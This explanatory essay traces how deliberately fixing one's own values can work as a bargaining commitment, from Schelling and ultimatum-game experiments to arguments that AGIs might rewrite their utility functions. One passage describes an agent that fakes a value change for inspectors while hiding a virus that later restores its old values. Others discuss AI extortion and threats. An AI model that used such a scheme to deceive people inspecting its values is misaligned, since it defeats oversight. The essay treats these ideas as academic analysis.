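# Fixing One's Own Values as a Bargaining Commitment

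## What commitment is, and what it would mean to fix one's values

Fixing one's own values as a bargaining commitment means deliberately and permanently changing what one wants so that other people will bargain differently. "Values" here means what an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. For example, if a ruler became incapable of wanting to give up a province, the neighbours might stop asking for it. The idea builds on an old finding that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. It also depends on a technology that does not yet exist, which would rewrite a mind's values precisely and permanently. The gain is far from certain, because two rivals who both fix their values can deadlock, and someone who has done so cannot correct a mistake.

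### Binding oneself in a bargain

The older half of the idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls thinking of it in graduate school and then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) studied the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other, and left aside the part in which the two sides look for improvements that benefit both.

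Schelling's main example is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer. He does not give the seller's minimum price, so suppose it is $15,000. If bargaining fails, the buyer keeps his money and the seller keeps the house. These are their disagreement outcomes, and both sides prefer any price between $15,000 and $20,000 to them. This makes it hard for either side to insist on a particprice within that range, because each would accept a worse one rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it.

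The buyer would like to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves nothing if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. Schelling's answer is to make it true. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and then the house really would be worth only $16,000 to him. But he would gain nothing, since he would be paying less for something less useful. A bet works better. The buyer signs an enforceable contract with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 he would now spend $22,000 in all on a house worth $20,000, so he would walk away, and he would do the same at every other price above $16,000. At $16,000 he comes out $4,000 ahead and the bet costs him nothing. The seller can take that or keep the house, and he takes it. (A forfeit of $4,000 would have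 been enough.)

This bet is a commitment, an act that removes or penalises one's own later options in order to change what others do. It works only if the seller can see it and the buyer cannot get out of it. Schelling noticed that the bet is easier to get out of than it looks. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party collects nothing on a sale at $16,000, so the modest sum is attractive, and once the buyer is released, the buyer and seller are again bargaining without a commitment.

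The seller can use the same tactic. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. In that society, the first person to name a price with those words wins, whether that is the buyer at $16,000 or the seller at $19,000. But suppose they bargain by letter, and a pledge binds as soon as its author signs it. The buyer may then sign for $16,000 while the seller is signing for $19,000. Neither can then change their price, so a sale both wanted does not happen.

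Game theorists call the simplest form of this contest Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. Each does best by driving straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other's best choice is to swerve. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a similar game about ownership. Two people can each claim an asset worth 99, and if both claim it, each loses 1 in the fight. When nothing settles who will defer, the only stable pattern in which both behave alike is for each to claim 99 times in 100, and on average they gain nothing. If one could visibly commit to claiming, that person would gain 99 and the other would do no worse than before.

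### Why ordinary threats fail

In the house sale, the buyer only has to keep his offer where it is. A threat is harder to commit to, because the person making it says he will do something harmful that he would rather not do. Schelling's examples include a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour. If management refuses the few cents, a strike can no longer prevent the refusal, and it would cost the union more than the money is worth. Management can foresee this and ignore the threat. A threat or promise is credible when others expect the person who made it to carry it out when the time comes. The union's threat is not credible, even though the union would gain if it were, since management would then pay and there would be no strike.

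In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) calls a statement a "threat" if the speaker would prefer not to carry it out when the time came, and a "warning" if he would want to carry it out anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them in any case. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot, and the trespasser has reason to doubt that he will.

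The ultimatum game reduces the problem to a single exchange. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other accepts, both receive their shares, and if she rejects, both receive nothing. A responder who cares only about money will accept any positive amount, so she cannot credibly threaten to reject a small one, and a proposer who knows this can keep almost everything. Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, found that people play differently. According to the figures in Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and an even split was the most common offer. When the players came back a week later, the average fell to 32 per cent, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. Those who rejected lost money in that round, but a responder whose proposer knew in advance that she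 would reject anything under 40 per cent could expect to be offered 40.

Schelling saw that a person's motives could commit him as a contract would. In his 1956 essay he suggests that a threatener might pretend that his desire for revenge outweighs the damage to himself, and adds that this option is "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful". Later writers developed this idea into a theory of emotions as commitments.

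### Actions, dispositions and values

A person can bind an action, a disposition or a value. The driver without a steering wheel has bound an action, because the car goes straight whatever the other driver does. A country that rigs its missiles to launch automatically if an enemy attacks has bound a disposition, which is a rule for how it will respond to whatever the other side does. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling explains the difference by the order of play. Committing to an action amounts to moving first. A threat fixes a strategy for moving second, so it works only if the other side has to move first or can promise in advance how it will behave.

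Neither of these requires any change in what the person wants. The driver still wants to live, and the leaders who set the missiles to launch automatically may desperately wish they could stop them when the time comes. Binding a value means changing what the person wants. Leaders who had come to desire revenge for its own sake would not need an automatic launch, because they would prefer to retaliate.

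The house sale shows how similar a bet and a change of values can be in practice. By the buyer's original values, the ones he holds when he decides to change himself, buying the house at price *p* is worth 20,000 − *p*. The bet adds an outside penalty without changing those values. Suppose he could instead make himself hate paying more than $16,000 for this house exactly as much as he would hate losing $5,000. By his adopted values, the ones he holds afterwards, buying at any price above $16,000 is worth 15,000 − *p*, which is negative at every such price. He refuses the same offers as the man with the bet, but the seller has no third party to pay off.

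He might also make a cruder change and simply like the house less, so that by his adopted values it is worth only $16,000. Moving his business made the house less useful to him, but this changes only his opinion of it. If he then buys at $16,000, he has gained nothing by his adopted values and $4,000 by his original ones. Whether the manoeuvre succeeded depends on which values we use to judge it, and the same question arises whenever someone proposes to profit by changing what they want. One way to avoid the question is to look only at the material payoff, meaning the resources an agent ends up with, however it feels about them. By that measure the buyer has gained, because he has the same house for less money.

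A value also applies to more situations than a bet. The bet covers only one house, but if the buyer made himself hate overpaying in general, he would hate it in every later purchase, including some in which a little flexibility would have served him well. This breadth can help, since nobody has to foresee each situation and write a rule for it, but it makes the side effects hard to predict.

Schelling did not think that changing one's values was a practical option. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he retells a scene from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A man who makes explosives for anarchists walks past the London police unharmed because he carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps one hand on the detonator. The man explains that the explosive protects him only because the police believe he would use it, and that they believe this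 because of his character. Schelling concludes that many deterrent threats rest on character. But "it is not easy to change our character," he writes, and becoming fanatical would be a great sacrifice to make for convincing threats. He advises governments to arrange their circumstances instead, as a general does when he burns the bridge behind his own army.

Economists had a separate reason for treating values as given. Myerson explains that a theorist who lets preferences vary can "solve" poverty by having the poor learn to love it, so most economic models take preferences as given. That rule is sensible for judging institutions, but it limits a model if the people in it can choose their own preferences and have a reason to.

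### Changing a value and making it unalterable

Someone who can change a value once can presumably change it again. A seller who learns that the buyer has made himself hate prices above $16,000 might wait for him to change back, or offer him something to do so. A changed value therefore works as a commitment only as long as others expect it to last. The extreme case is a *fixed* value, which neither its holder nor anyone else can later change.

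Permanence matters most when a threat has failed. Schelling's 1956 essay describes how, between ordinary people, the threat then has no purpose and carrying it out would hurt both sides, so both have an interest in undoing the commitment, even if they cannot agree on how. A threatener who has come to want revenge for its own sake no longer shares that interest, though he may again if time or his friends soften him. If his values are fixed, he will never share it again, and the other side cannot negotiate a way out with him.

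Many bargains don't require a permanent change of values. The buyer's stubbornness about the house only has to outlast the sale, and he could then go back to his old tastes without losing anything. Permanent change makes sense only if the need for it also lasts, as in a rivalry with no foreseeable end, or if it is hard to convince anyone that a reversible change will stay in place long enough.

### Why the question arises now

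People today can change their own values only clumsily. They can spend time with different people, change what they read and watch, meditate or take drugs, but the results are hard to predict. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people will probably become able to choose precisely which beliefs and preferences to have. He calls this strong self-modification. It is easiest to imagine for digital people, minds that run on computers, because their preferences would be stored in code or in the numerical weights of a neural network, which someone who understood AI well enough could edit. With enough neuroscience, biological people might eventually do something similar by changing their neurons and neurotransmitters.

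He also points out that a change in preference can last even if it is reversible, as long as the person wants to keep the new preference. His example is a person who chooses to want to obey a particular religious teacher and to want to go on wanting it.

Keeping a value in place is a separate problem from editing it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) examine how institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep their values in place. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A computer can store a description of some values almost perfectly for millions of years, using redundant copies and error correction. But a mind that uses those values has to keep learning, and learning may change them. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if the same is true of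 AGI, nobody can be sure that new experience won't change its values. They suggest remedies, such as starting up an untouched copy of the original system whenever an important decision comes up and asking it what to do. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. That judgement is about institutions that can use copies and supervisors. A single mind that kept learning, with no earlier version of itself to consult, would have fewer safeguards.

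*AGI and Lock-in* also gives the usual definition of global value lock-in, which might follow if many powerful agents held on to their values in this way. Before the time of lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in by what is almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* defines it by what is likely to happen instead, because Ord's version requires a view about what each agent is able to do, which is hard to settle for agents created to dislike certain changes. The obedient follower in MacAskill's example raises the same difficulty.

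Under this definition, one person who fixes her values has not locked in anything for the world. She contributes to lock-in if she has great power, keeps it for a very long time, and the others who hold power are equally unlikely to change. Lock-in can also happen without anyone altering their own mind, for example if a dominant government hands the enforcement of its constitution to an AGI. The definition is also neutral about quality. As its source acknowledges, it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and remains open to argument.

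A person may fix a value from conviction, because she thinks it right and does not want to lose it, or from a strategic motive, to influence rivals. Most of the cases that MacAskill describes are closer to conviction than to bargaining. Conviction gives her a reason to keep the values she already has, whereas strategy may give her a reason to take on new ones, such as an obstinacy about territory or a taste for revenge, provided that her rivals will react to them. A believer might also fix her faith with nobody watching, but for a strategist an unseen commitment is, in Schelling's phrase, "a needless surrender of flexibility". The two motives will often look alike from outside. Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell a calculated use of the tactic from an intuitive or accidental one, and a person who fixes a sincere belief gets whatever bargaining advantage comes with it, even if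 she was not looking for one.

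## The view that fixed values win a larger share

Suppose two agents have to divide $100, and both get nothing if they cannot agree. One of them has changed its utility function so that agreeing to less than $80 would be a disaster by its own lights. The other cares only about money. It can offer $80 and keep $20, or offer less and keep nothing, so it will probably offer $80. (If both had made the same change, neither would get anything.)

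This example comes from a paper that Haggstrom wrote with Miller, an economist, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and announced in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (Haggstrom, 2020). They argue that an AGI might have reason to modify its own utility function to bargain, promise and threaten more effectively, and to resist blackmail.

The agent has to hate *agreeing* to less than $80, just as Schelling's house buyer lost his bet only if he bought at too high a price. For example, accepting *x* dollars could be worth *x* to the agent if *x* is at least 80 and *x* − 1,000 if it is less, while a breakdown is worth 0. An offer of $50 is then worth −950, so the agent turns it down. If the agent instead hated *having* less than $80, a breakdown would be as bad as accepting $50, because the agent would then have nothing, and it might as well take the $50.

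The example also assumes that the rival will settle for $20. Many people would not, judging by the responders who turned down money in the ultimatum game. The case is strongest against a rival that decides by calculation rather than emotion, such as a firm, a government in calmer times, or an AI system built to maximise profit.

Any extra share the agent wins this way comes from its rival. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes AI systems' ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use" because it can help parties who do not trust each other to cooperate, but can also enable extortion and brinkmanship.

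### An exception to the rule of keeping one's goals

Changing one's utility function looks like a strange way to get what one wants, because an agent has to judge the change by the goal it has now. An AI system that wants paperclips would make fewer of them if it wanted thumbtacks instead, so it keeps its goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that sufficiently powerful AI systems would guard their utility functions for this reason. He illustrated the danger with an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them.

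He allowed three exceptions, two of which he thought obscure or unlikely. The other, which he credited to Carl Shulman, applies to conflicts. An agent might add a term to its utility function so that it values retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating also harms the agent, and then reveal the change to a possible attacker.

For example, suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a raid, but if the victim retaliated, the victim would lose 5 and the attacker would lose 20. A victim with its original values has no reason to retaliate after a raid, and the attacker, knowing this, raids. Now suppose the victim changes its values so that it counts each unit an attacker loses as a gain of half a unit. Retaliating would then gain it 10 and lose it 5, so it would retaliate, and the attacker would end up 10 worse off than if it had not raided. If the attacker understands this, it doesn't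 raid. The victim then never has to retaliate, and even by its original values it is better off than if it had kept them.

Miller and his co-authors turned this exception into a more general account. They expect an AGI to want to change its utility function mainly when three conditions hold:

1. It expects the change to make it better off by its old utility function.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
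3. Others can observe its utility function, at least in part.

Expecting to be better off is probably enough by itself, and the other conditions explain when an agent would expect that. An AGI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would have little use for stubbornness or a taste for revenge, because it could take what it wanted whatever others thought of it. An agent that changed its values in secret would refuse good offers and get no concessions in return. There are a few odd exceptions, such as an agent that wants to change its utility function for its own sake.

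The account does not predict which values such an agent would adopt. Miller and his co-authors say that nobody knows what negotiations an AGI will face or what it will learn about negotiating, so they are very uncertain how it would change itself to gain an advantage.

### Why acting tough is not enough

They also raise a puzzle about their own argument. Suppose π is the best way for the agent to behave by its original values, and π′ is the best way by its adopted values. If the change makes the agent better off by its original values, then π′ does better than π by those values, even though π was supposed to be the best. Why doesn't the agent keep its original values and behave as π′ requires?

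They answer that changing one's values can be part of the best behaviour. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions. He will shoot the agent, and then destroy everything it values, unless it adopts the utility function he chooses. Pretending to adopt it would not help, because he checks the agent's values, not its behaviour.

There is no scanner in the $100 example, but the rival's offer still depends on how it expects the agent to respond to a low offer. With its original values, the agent might announce that it will refuse $50, and even plan to, but this threat is as empty as the union's threat to strike over a few cents. The agent can therefore say that it will refuse anything under $80, but it would not follow through.

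This answer assumes that the agent decides at each step by the values it has at that moment. An agent that could carry out a plan merely because it had adopted it would not need new values. Decision theorists disagree about whether a fully rational agent would carry out a plan for that reason. Miller and his co-authors think the dispute probably matters for some of their cases, including blackmail, but they leave it aside.

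Human emotions are a more familiar example. Winter, Garcia-Jurado and Mendez-Naya (2012), in *Mental Equilibrium and Rational Emotions*, argue that people sometimes get into an emotional state because it serves them, and that the state has to be genuine to work as a commitment. They give a thought experiment about a cancelled flight. In one version, the other passengers go home quietly. In the other, an acquaintance says he got a seat on a different flight by being very assertive with the staff. They suggest that a traveller who decides to try the same will probably get angry quite quickly, and will not be pretending. They also cite their own experiment on the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The receivers' emotional reactions depended strongly on whether they had an incentive to react.

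### Choosing values first and playing the game afterwards

The argument so far fits a model with two stages, the preference-choice model. In the first stage each player adopts a utility function, and the other player sees it. In the second they play the game, and each does the best it can by its adopted utility function, given what the other does. Write *U* for the agent's original values, *U′* for its adopted values and *R* for the values of its rival, and let *s*(*U′*, *R*) be the outcome when the two of them play. The agent plays by *U′*, but *U* is the measure of whether the change was a success. Adopting *U′* pays if

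*U*(*s*(*U′*, *R*)) > *U*(*s*(*U*, *R*)).

In the $100 example, if the rival makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer in whole dollars, the left side is 80 and the right side is about 1. When both players can choose their values, a pair of choices is stable if neither player could serve its original values better by adopting different ones. Winter and his colleagues call the resulting outcome a mental equilibrium. *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) uses a similar model and traces the approach back at least to Becker's 1976 work.

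Adopting new values cannot help an agent if its rival's behaviour stays the same, because the agent was already playing its best response by *U*. The agent benefits only if it gains more from the rival's reaction than it loses by acting on values that are not its own. *Strategic Choice of Preferences*, by Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues, gives an example that shows both amounts clearly. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

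| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| Down | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |

The column player does better with Right whatever the row player does. The row player knows this and chooses Up, so the row player gets 6 and the column player gets 1. Now suppose the column player becomes indifferent to the payoffs and picks a column by tossing a coin. Up is then worth 3 on average to the row player and Down is worth 4.5, so the row player moves to Down. Right would now give the column player 6 instead of 1, and tossing a coin instead of always choosing Right lowers this to an average of 5.5. The row player's payoff falls from 6 to an average of 4.5.

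At this point the column player would do better by its original values if it chose Right every time and collected the full 6. But the row player would go back to Up if it thought this possible. Wolpert and colleagues note that, in general, if players could signal one set of preferences and then play by another, the game would return to the equilibrium of their original preferences.

The adopted values can be less drastic than indifference or a horror of $79. In *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, Halpern, Heller and Winter (2023) let players change their values only by ceasing to distinguish between some outcomes. A car buyer hoping for an offer near $16,000 might come to see $20,000 as just as bad as $22,000, and both as worse than $16,000. They also find that this achieves nothing in games where whatever one player gains the other loses, because the rival can ignore the commitment and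 do as well as before. Dividing $100 is different because both sides lose if they fail to agree, and the unbending agent's whole advantage depends on its rival wanting to avoid that.

The model shows that a larger share is possible, but it is poor at predicting who will get it. Winter and colleagues prove that when two players can adopt any values, any outcome can be stable if it gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee for itself. In the ultimatum game neither player can guarantee itself more than zero, so any division can be stable, including $80 for the proposer, $80 for the responder and an even split. The result in the $100 example requires a further assumption, either that only one side can change its values or that it changes them first.

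### How much toughness pays

The agent in the $100 example could have demanded more. It knows that there is $100 to divide and that its rival will take any positive amount, so it could have made itself hate anything under $99. Real bargainers seldom know so much, and those who demand too much lose deals. In *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (2004), the economists Aviad Heifetz and Ella Segev studied bargaining in which neither side knows how much the other would give up.

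Heifetz and Segev model a seller and a buyer who each know what a good is worth to themselves but not to the other. In a simple version, which they later set out with the law professor Eric Talley, each valuation is equally likely to be anything between two limits, say $0 and $100. Bargainers also differ in toughness. A seller with a toughness of $10 feels, while bargaining, that the good is worth $10 more to her than it really is, and a buyer with the same toughness feels that it is worth $10 less to him. Each can observe how tough the other is. The population starts with people of many degrees of toughness and softness, who meet at random and bargain. Those who make more real money become more common, either because they have more descendants or because others imitate them. Under a certain class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

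Heifetz and colleagues work through one such procedure, a sealed-bid auction. The seller and the buyer each write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. When neither side is tough, they trade whenever the good is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller, and each side gains $7.03 on average, counting the many meetings that end without a sale.

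If only the seller has a toughness of $10, the formulas in their paper imply that she asks for $7.50 more than before and that the buyer, who knows her toughness, bids $2.50 more. The price is $5 higher in the sales that still happen. Other sales are lost, because the good now has to be worth at least $32.50 more to the buyer than to the seller. The seller's average gain rises from $7.03 to $7.40, while the buyer's falls from $7.03 to $5.13. She now gets 59 per cent of the total gain instead of half, but because the total is smaller, she is only about 5 per cent better off in money.

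Whether toughness raises a seller's profit depends on the bargaining procedure. Her first dollar of toughness makes her real profit on each completed sale $1 higher than the profit she feels she is making. It also narrows the range of values over which the two sides can agree by 1 per cent. Sales become rarer and the gain she feels from each becomes smaller, so the total gain she feels falls by about 3 per cent. The first dollar is worth having if her average felt gain per completed sale is below $33.33, because 3 per cent of that gain is then less than $1.

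The result therefore covers procedures in which each side's average gain from a completed trade is less than a third of the largest gain possible. These procedures allow a fair number of middling deals as well as the most profitable ones. The result excludes procedures that allow only the very best deals, because each of those deals is worth too much to put at risk. Heifetz and his colleagues note that virtually all the bargaining equilibria they found in the literature have a combined average gain below two thirds of the maximum, as the condition requires for the two sides together.

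Within the class there is a formula for how tough people become. Let *a* be the seller's average gain per completed trade and *b* the buyer's, both as fractions of the largest possible gain. The seller's toughness settles at

(1 − 3*a*) / (4 − 3(*a* + *b*)),

again as a fraction of that gain, and the buyer's formula is the same with *b* in place of *a* on top. In the sealed-bid auction *a* and *b* are both a quarter, so the answer is one tenth, or $10 on the scale used here. (Both sides are worse off there than if neither were tough.) One tenth is also the most that the formula gives for any procedure that treats the two sides alike and that traders join voluntarily and without a subsidy.

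This is better evidence for the view than the $100 example, because it accounts for deals lost through stubbornness, and some stubbornness still benefits the bargainer. But it supports slightly exaggerating one's case, not being horrified by any share under 80 per cent. It also depends on each side being able to see how tough the other is. And the toughness in this model disappears once the bargaining is over, when the seller is glad to have the money.

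### What permanence adds

None of the gains described so far came from making values permanent. Imagine an agent that cares only about money and whose values nobody, including the agent itself, can ever change. If its rival offers it $1 of the $100, it will accept, because it prefers a dollar to nothing. Fixing its values only ensures that it would accept the same offer later too. A threat to refuse is credible because of what the agent wants, so an agent with ordinary wants can fix them without becoming any harder to bargain with.

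It is also hard to choose which values to fix. Miller and his co-authors point out that demanding $80 of the $100 looks close to blackmail, whereas demanding $50 seems reasonable, as does a barista's refusal to sell a $3.95 latte for less. An agent that simply hated giving in to other people's terms would refuse the barista's price too, and so could never buy coffee.

The adopted values, like the house buyer's stubbornness, have to outlast the bargain. Winter and his colleagues consider what would happen if players had to be in whatever emotional state gave them the highest material payoff at every stage of a game. In games where players move in turn and can see all earlier moves, the outcomes would again be those of ordinary calculating players. A responder offered $1 would get rid of her anger, because she would refuse the dollar if she stayed angry.

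An adopted value tends to last even if it is not fixed. An agent that now hates agreeing to less than $80 will judge any proposal to remove that hatred by its current values, which make it awful for its future self to accept such a deal. This reasoning led Omohundro to expect AI systems to guard their goals, and it applies to new goals as well as old ones. Making the value permanent also protects it in cases where this reasoning fails.

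An agent that changes its values to win trust can later be pressured into abandoning its original goal. Miller and his co-authors imagine one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To be able to trust each other, both change their values to give paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, detests paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared values, a peaceful universe with a huge number of thumbtacks and no paperclips is better than a war, so both agree. The first agent has consented to every step, and it now hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

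Their remedy is to add a condition at the time of the first change, so that the agent will strongly resist any later change that would leave it worse off by its *original* values. This would have protected it from the third agent, but the thumbtack agent wanted a partner with a lasting fondness for thumbtacks, and it would have less trust in one that might drop that fondness whenever doing so meant more paperclips. Values that nobody can change at all avoid this loss of trust, and threatening their holder to make it adopt others is pointless.

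A patient rival could also try to use argument to bring about the drift in values that *AGI and Lock-in* describes in minds that keep learning. Someone who became stubborn about territory for strategic reasons might not stay stubborn through years of talks with reasonable neighbours. If that value is fixed, the neighbours can still change the person's beliefs about the facts or offer terms that satisfy the value, but they cannot argue the person out of it.

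Waiting is often enough to overcome an attitude that a person has adopted for bargaining. Wolpert and his colleagues cite an experiment on the ultimatum game in which responders who had little time to decide rejected low offers far more often than those who had longer. They take this to mean that people can drop an adopted attitude, with some effort, if they have time. A proposer who knew this would make a low offer and give the responder until the next day to reply, but the delay would not help against a responder with fixed values.

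Finally, an agent might arrange to change back. Its adopted values will sometimes lead it to do things that are bad by its original ones, so by its original values it would do best if others only *believed* it had changed. Miller and his co-authors describe a subtle way to attempt this. The agent really does change, so anyone who inspects it will find the new values, but it first hides a computer virus near its own code that will restore the old ones after a certain time. Once changed, the agent doesn't want to change back, and may spend considerable resources searching for anything its earlier self might have planted. Its rivals will suspect the trick and make smaller concessions. In the $100 example, a rival who thought the horror of $79 would expire on Friday could wait until Saturday and offer $1. If the agent's values are fixed, no such mechanism can work, and a rival who is sure of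 this has no reason to wait.

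## The view that fixed values make promises and threats believable

The unbending agent in the $100 example gained only what its rival lost. But being unable to go back on one's word can also help both sides, because many bargains fail for lack of a believable promise. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his victim go, but is afraid that she will go to the police. She would gladly promise not to, but they both know that once she is free she will have no reason to keep the promise. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts Schelling's suggestion that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that he could give evidence against her if she gave evidence against him. But few victims have a crime that serious to confess. If she could visibly turn herself into someone who cannot bear to break a promise, he could let her go without a confession, and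 both of them would be better off.

In the 1980s the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued that ordinary emotions already work this way. Their models are about human feelings, not minds that can rewrite themselves, but they show when a believable promise benefits the person making it and how well other people must be able to recognise it.

### A selfish child and an emotional parent

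Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) studied a self-interested person who moves first and a second person whose feelings shape the reply. It builds on Gary Becker's 1974 model of a selfish child with a loving parent. Suppose a child can either work hard in the family shop or slack. Working hard leaves the child with $40 and the parent with $80, while slacking leaves each with $50. The parent sees what the child did and can then give the child some money.

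A parent who cares only about money gives the child nothing. The child expects this and slacks, because slacking leaves the child with $50 rather than $40. The family ends up $20 poorer than it could have been.

Now suppose the parent is benevolent and likes to split the family's money equally. If the child works hard, the parent gives the child $20, and each ends up with $60. If the child slacks, they already have $50 each, so the parent gives nothing. The child still cares only about money, but now works hard to get $60 instead of $50. Both are $10 richer than before.

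This works only if the parent is benevolent enough, but not too benevolent. A gift of less than $10 would leave the child better off slacking. A gift of more than $30 would still get the child to work hard, but the parent would end up with less than the $50 that a selfish parent gets. The parent might still feel good about the gift, but Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, argues that feeling good is not enough for such a parent to survive evolutionary competition with selfish players, because survival depends on the material payoff.

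The parent also has to act last. King Lear divides his kingdom between his daughters before they decide how to treat him. Hirshleifer uses the play as an example of benevolence failing to produce cooperation. His earlier note on Shakespeare and Becker is subtitled *The Importance of Having the Last Word*.

Hirshleifer calls this kind of benevolence an affection, a stable attitude towards a particular person. He distinguishes affections from passions, such as gratitude and anger, which respond to what the other person does. A parent with no special fondness for the child might give $20 out of gratitude for the hard work, with the same result.

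Anger can make the child work hard even without a gift. Suppose slacking would make the parent so angry that he would spend $5 to make the child $20 poorer. Slacking would then leave the child with $30 instead of $50, so the child works hard for $40. The parent gets $80 and never has to spend the $5, but the child ends up with $10 less than if the parent didn't get angry. For both to gain, the parent must also be grateful enough to give more than $10. A permanently malevolent parent couldn't get the child to work hard, because he would want to punish hard work too.

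People also care about why someone treated them well. If the parent knows that the child worked hard only to get the money, he may not feel very grateful. Netzer and Schmutzler, in *Rotten Kids with Bad Intentions*, model an egoist dealing with someone who responds to intentions this way, and find that the two treat each other unkindly in every equilibrium. The outcome is still generally more efficient than it would be between two egoists, but in a large class of two-stage games the players miss some gains that would have left neither of them worse off. This is a problem for anyone who adopts gratitude as a strategy and then deals with rivals who are also strategists.

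### A conscience that pays for itself

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks whether a selfish person who could choose his own values would give himself a conscience. He gives the example of a person who blushes when he lies. The blush is embarrassing at the time, but people who know about it can trust him when he does not blush. In Frank's model, tastes develop according to how well they solve problems of this kind, where people would gain by binding themselves to do something that will later look unattractive.

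He extended the argument in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. As Collins (2012) summarises it in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they would be better off letting the matter go. People who cared only about money might also stay honest to protect their reputations. But the money is available today and the damage to their reputations comes later, and Frank thinks people give too much weight to the present. Guilt helps because people feel it straight away. Collins agrees that this happens but thinks calculation matters more than Frank allows, since people adjust how honest they are to their chances of getting caught.

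In one of Frank's examples, two friends consider opening a restaurant, one as the cook and the other as the bookkeeper. Each could cheat the other, but for simplicity this version assumes that only the bookkeeper can. Each would earn $10,000 elsewhere if they didn't open the restaurant. Together they would make $40,000 from it, and an honest bookkeeper would take half. A dishonest one would take $35,000 and spend the other $5,000 covering his tracks, leaving the cook with nothing.

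A bookkeeper who cares only about money would cheat, since cheating would earn him $35,000 and honesty only $20,000. The cook expects this and turns him down, so each earns $10,000. If the bookkeeper instead has a conscience, and would hate cheating the cook as much as losing $20,000, then cheating is worth only $15,000 to him and he prefers to be honest. If the cook knows this, they open the restaurant and each earns $20,000, so the conscience doubles the bookkeeper's income.

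But if cooks cannot tell an honest bookkeeper from a dishonest one, a bookkeeper gains nothing by having a conscience. Either cooks trust nobody and every bookkeeper earns $10,000, or they trust everybody and the dishonest bookkeepers earn $15,000 more than the honest ones.

### How reliable the signs of honesty have to be

Real people can judge each other's honesty to some extent. Suppose honest bookkeepers make a good impression on 90 per cent of the cooks they meet, cheats make a good impression on 30 per cent, and cooks go into business only with those who impress them. Honest bookkeepers then earn $19,000 on average, and cheats $17,500. If the types that earn more become more common, through imitation or inheritance, honesty spreads.

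In general, let *p* be the chance that an honest bookkeeper makes a good impression and *q* the chance that a cheat does. Each time a cook trusts him, an honest bookkeeper earns $10,000 more than he would elsewhere, and a cheat earns $25,000 more. So honesty pays better only if

10*p* > 25*q*.

Honest people have to make a good impression at least two and a half times as often as cheats. If they do so 90 per cent of the time, honesty stops paying once cheats manage it 36 per cent of the time. The ratio depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If a cheat could get away with $60,000 from a bigger restaurant and everything else stayed the same, honest people would have to make a good impression five times as often. (The conscience would also have to be stronger, because guilt worth $20,000 would no longer stop him.)

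Cooks can also rely on their impressions only if enough bookkeepers are honest. When honest bookkeepers are very rare, most of those who make a good impression are cheats. If honest people make a good impression 90 per cent of the time and cheats 30 per cent, a cook should trust a good impression only when more than a quarter of bookkeepers are honest. Below that, cooks would do better to trust nobody, and honest people have no advantage. So honesty cannot spread from a few honest people scattered at random among cheats. They would have to find each other, and Collins says they would make a great effort to do so.

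The share of honest bookkeepers also has an upper limit. Once more than seven in eight are honest, even one who makes a bad impression is probably honest. Cooks then stop paying attention to impressions, and cheats do very well until there are enough of them for cooks to become careful again. The population therefore settles at about seven honest bookkeepers to every cheat.

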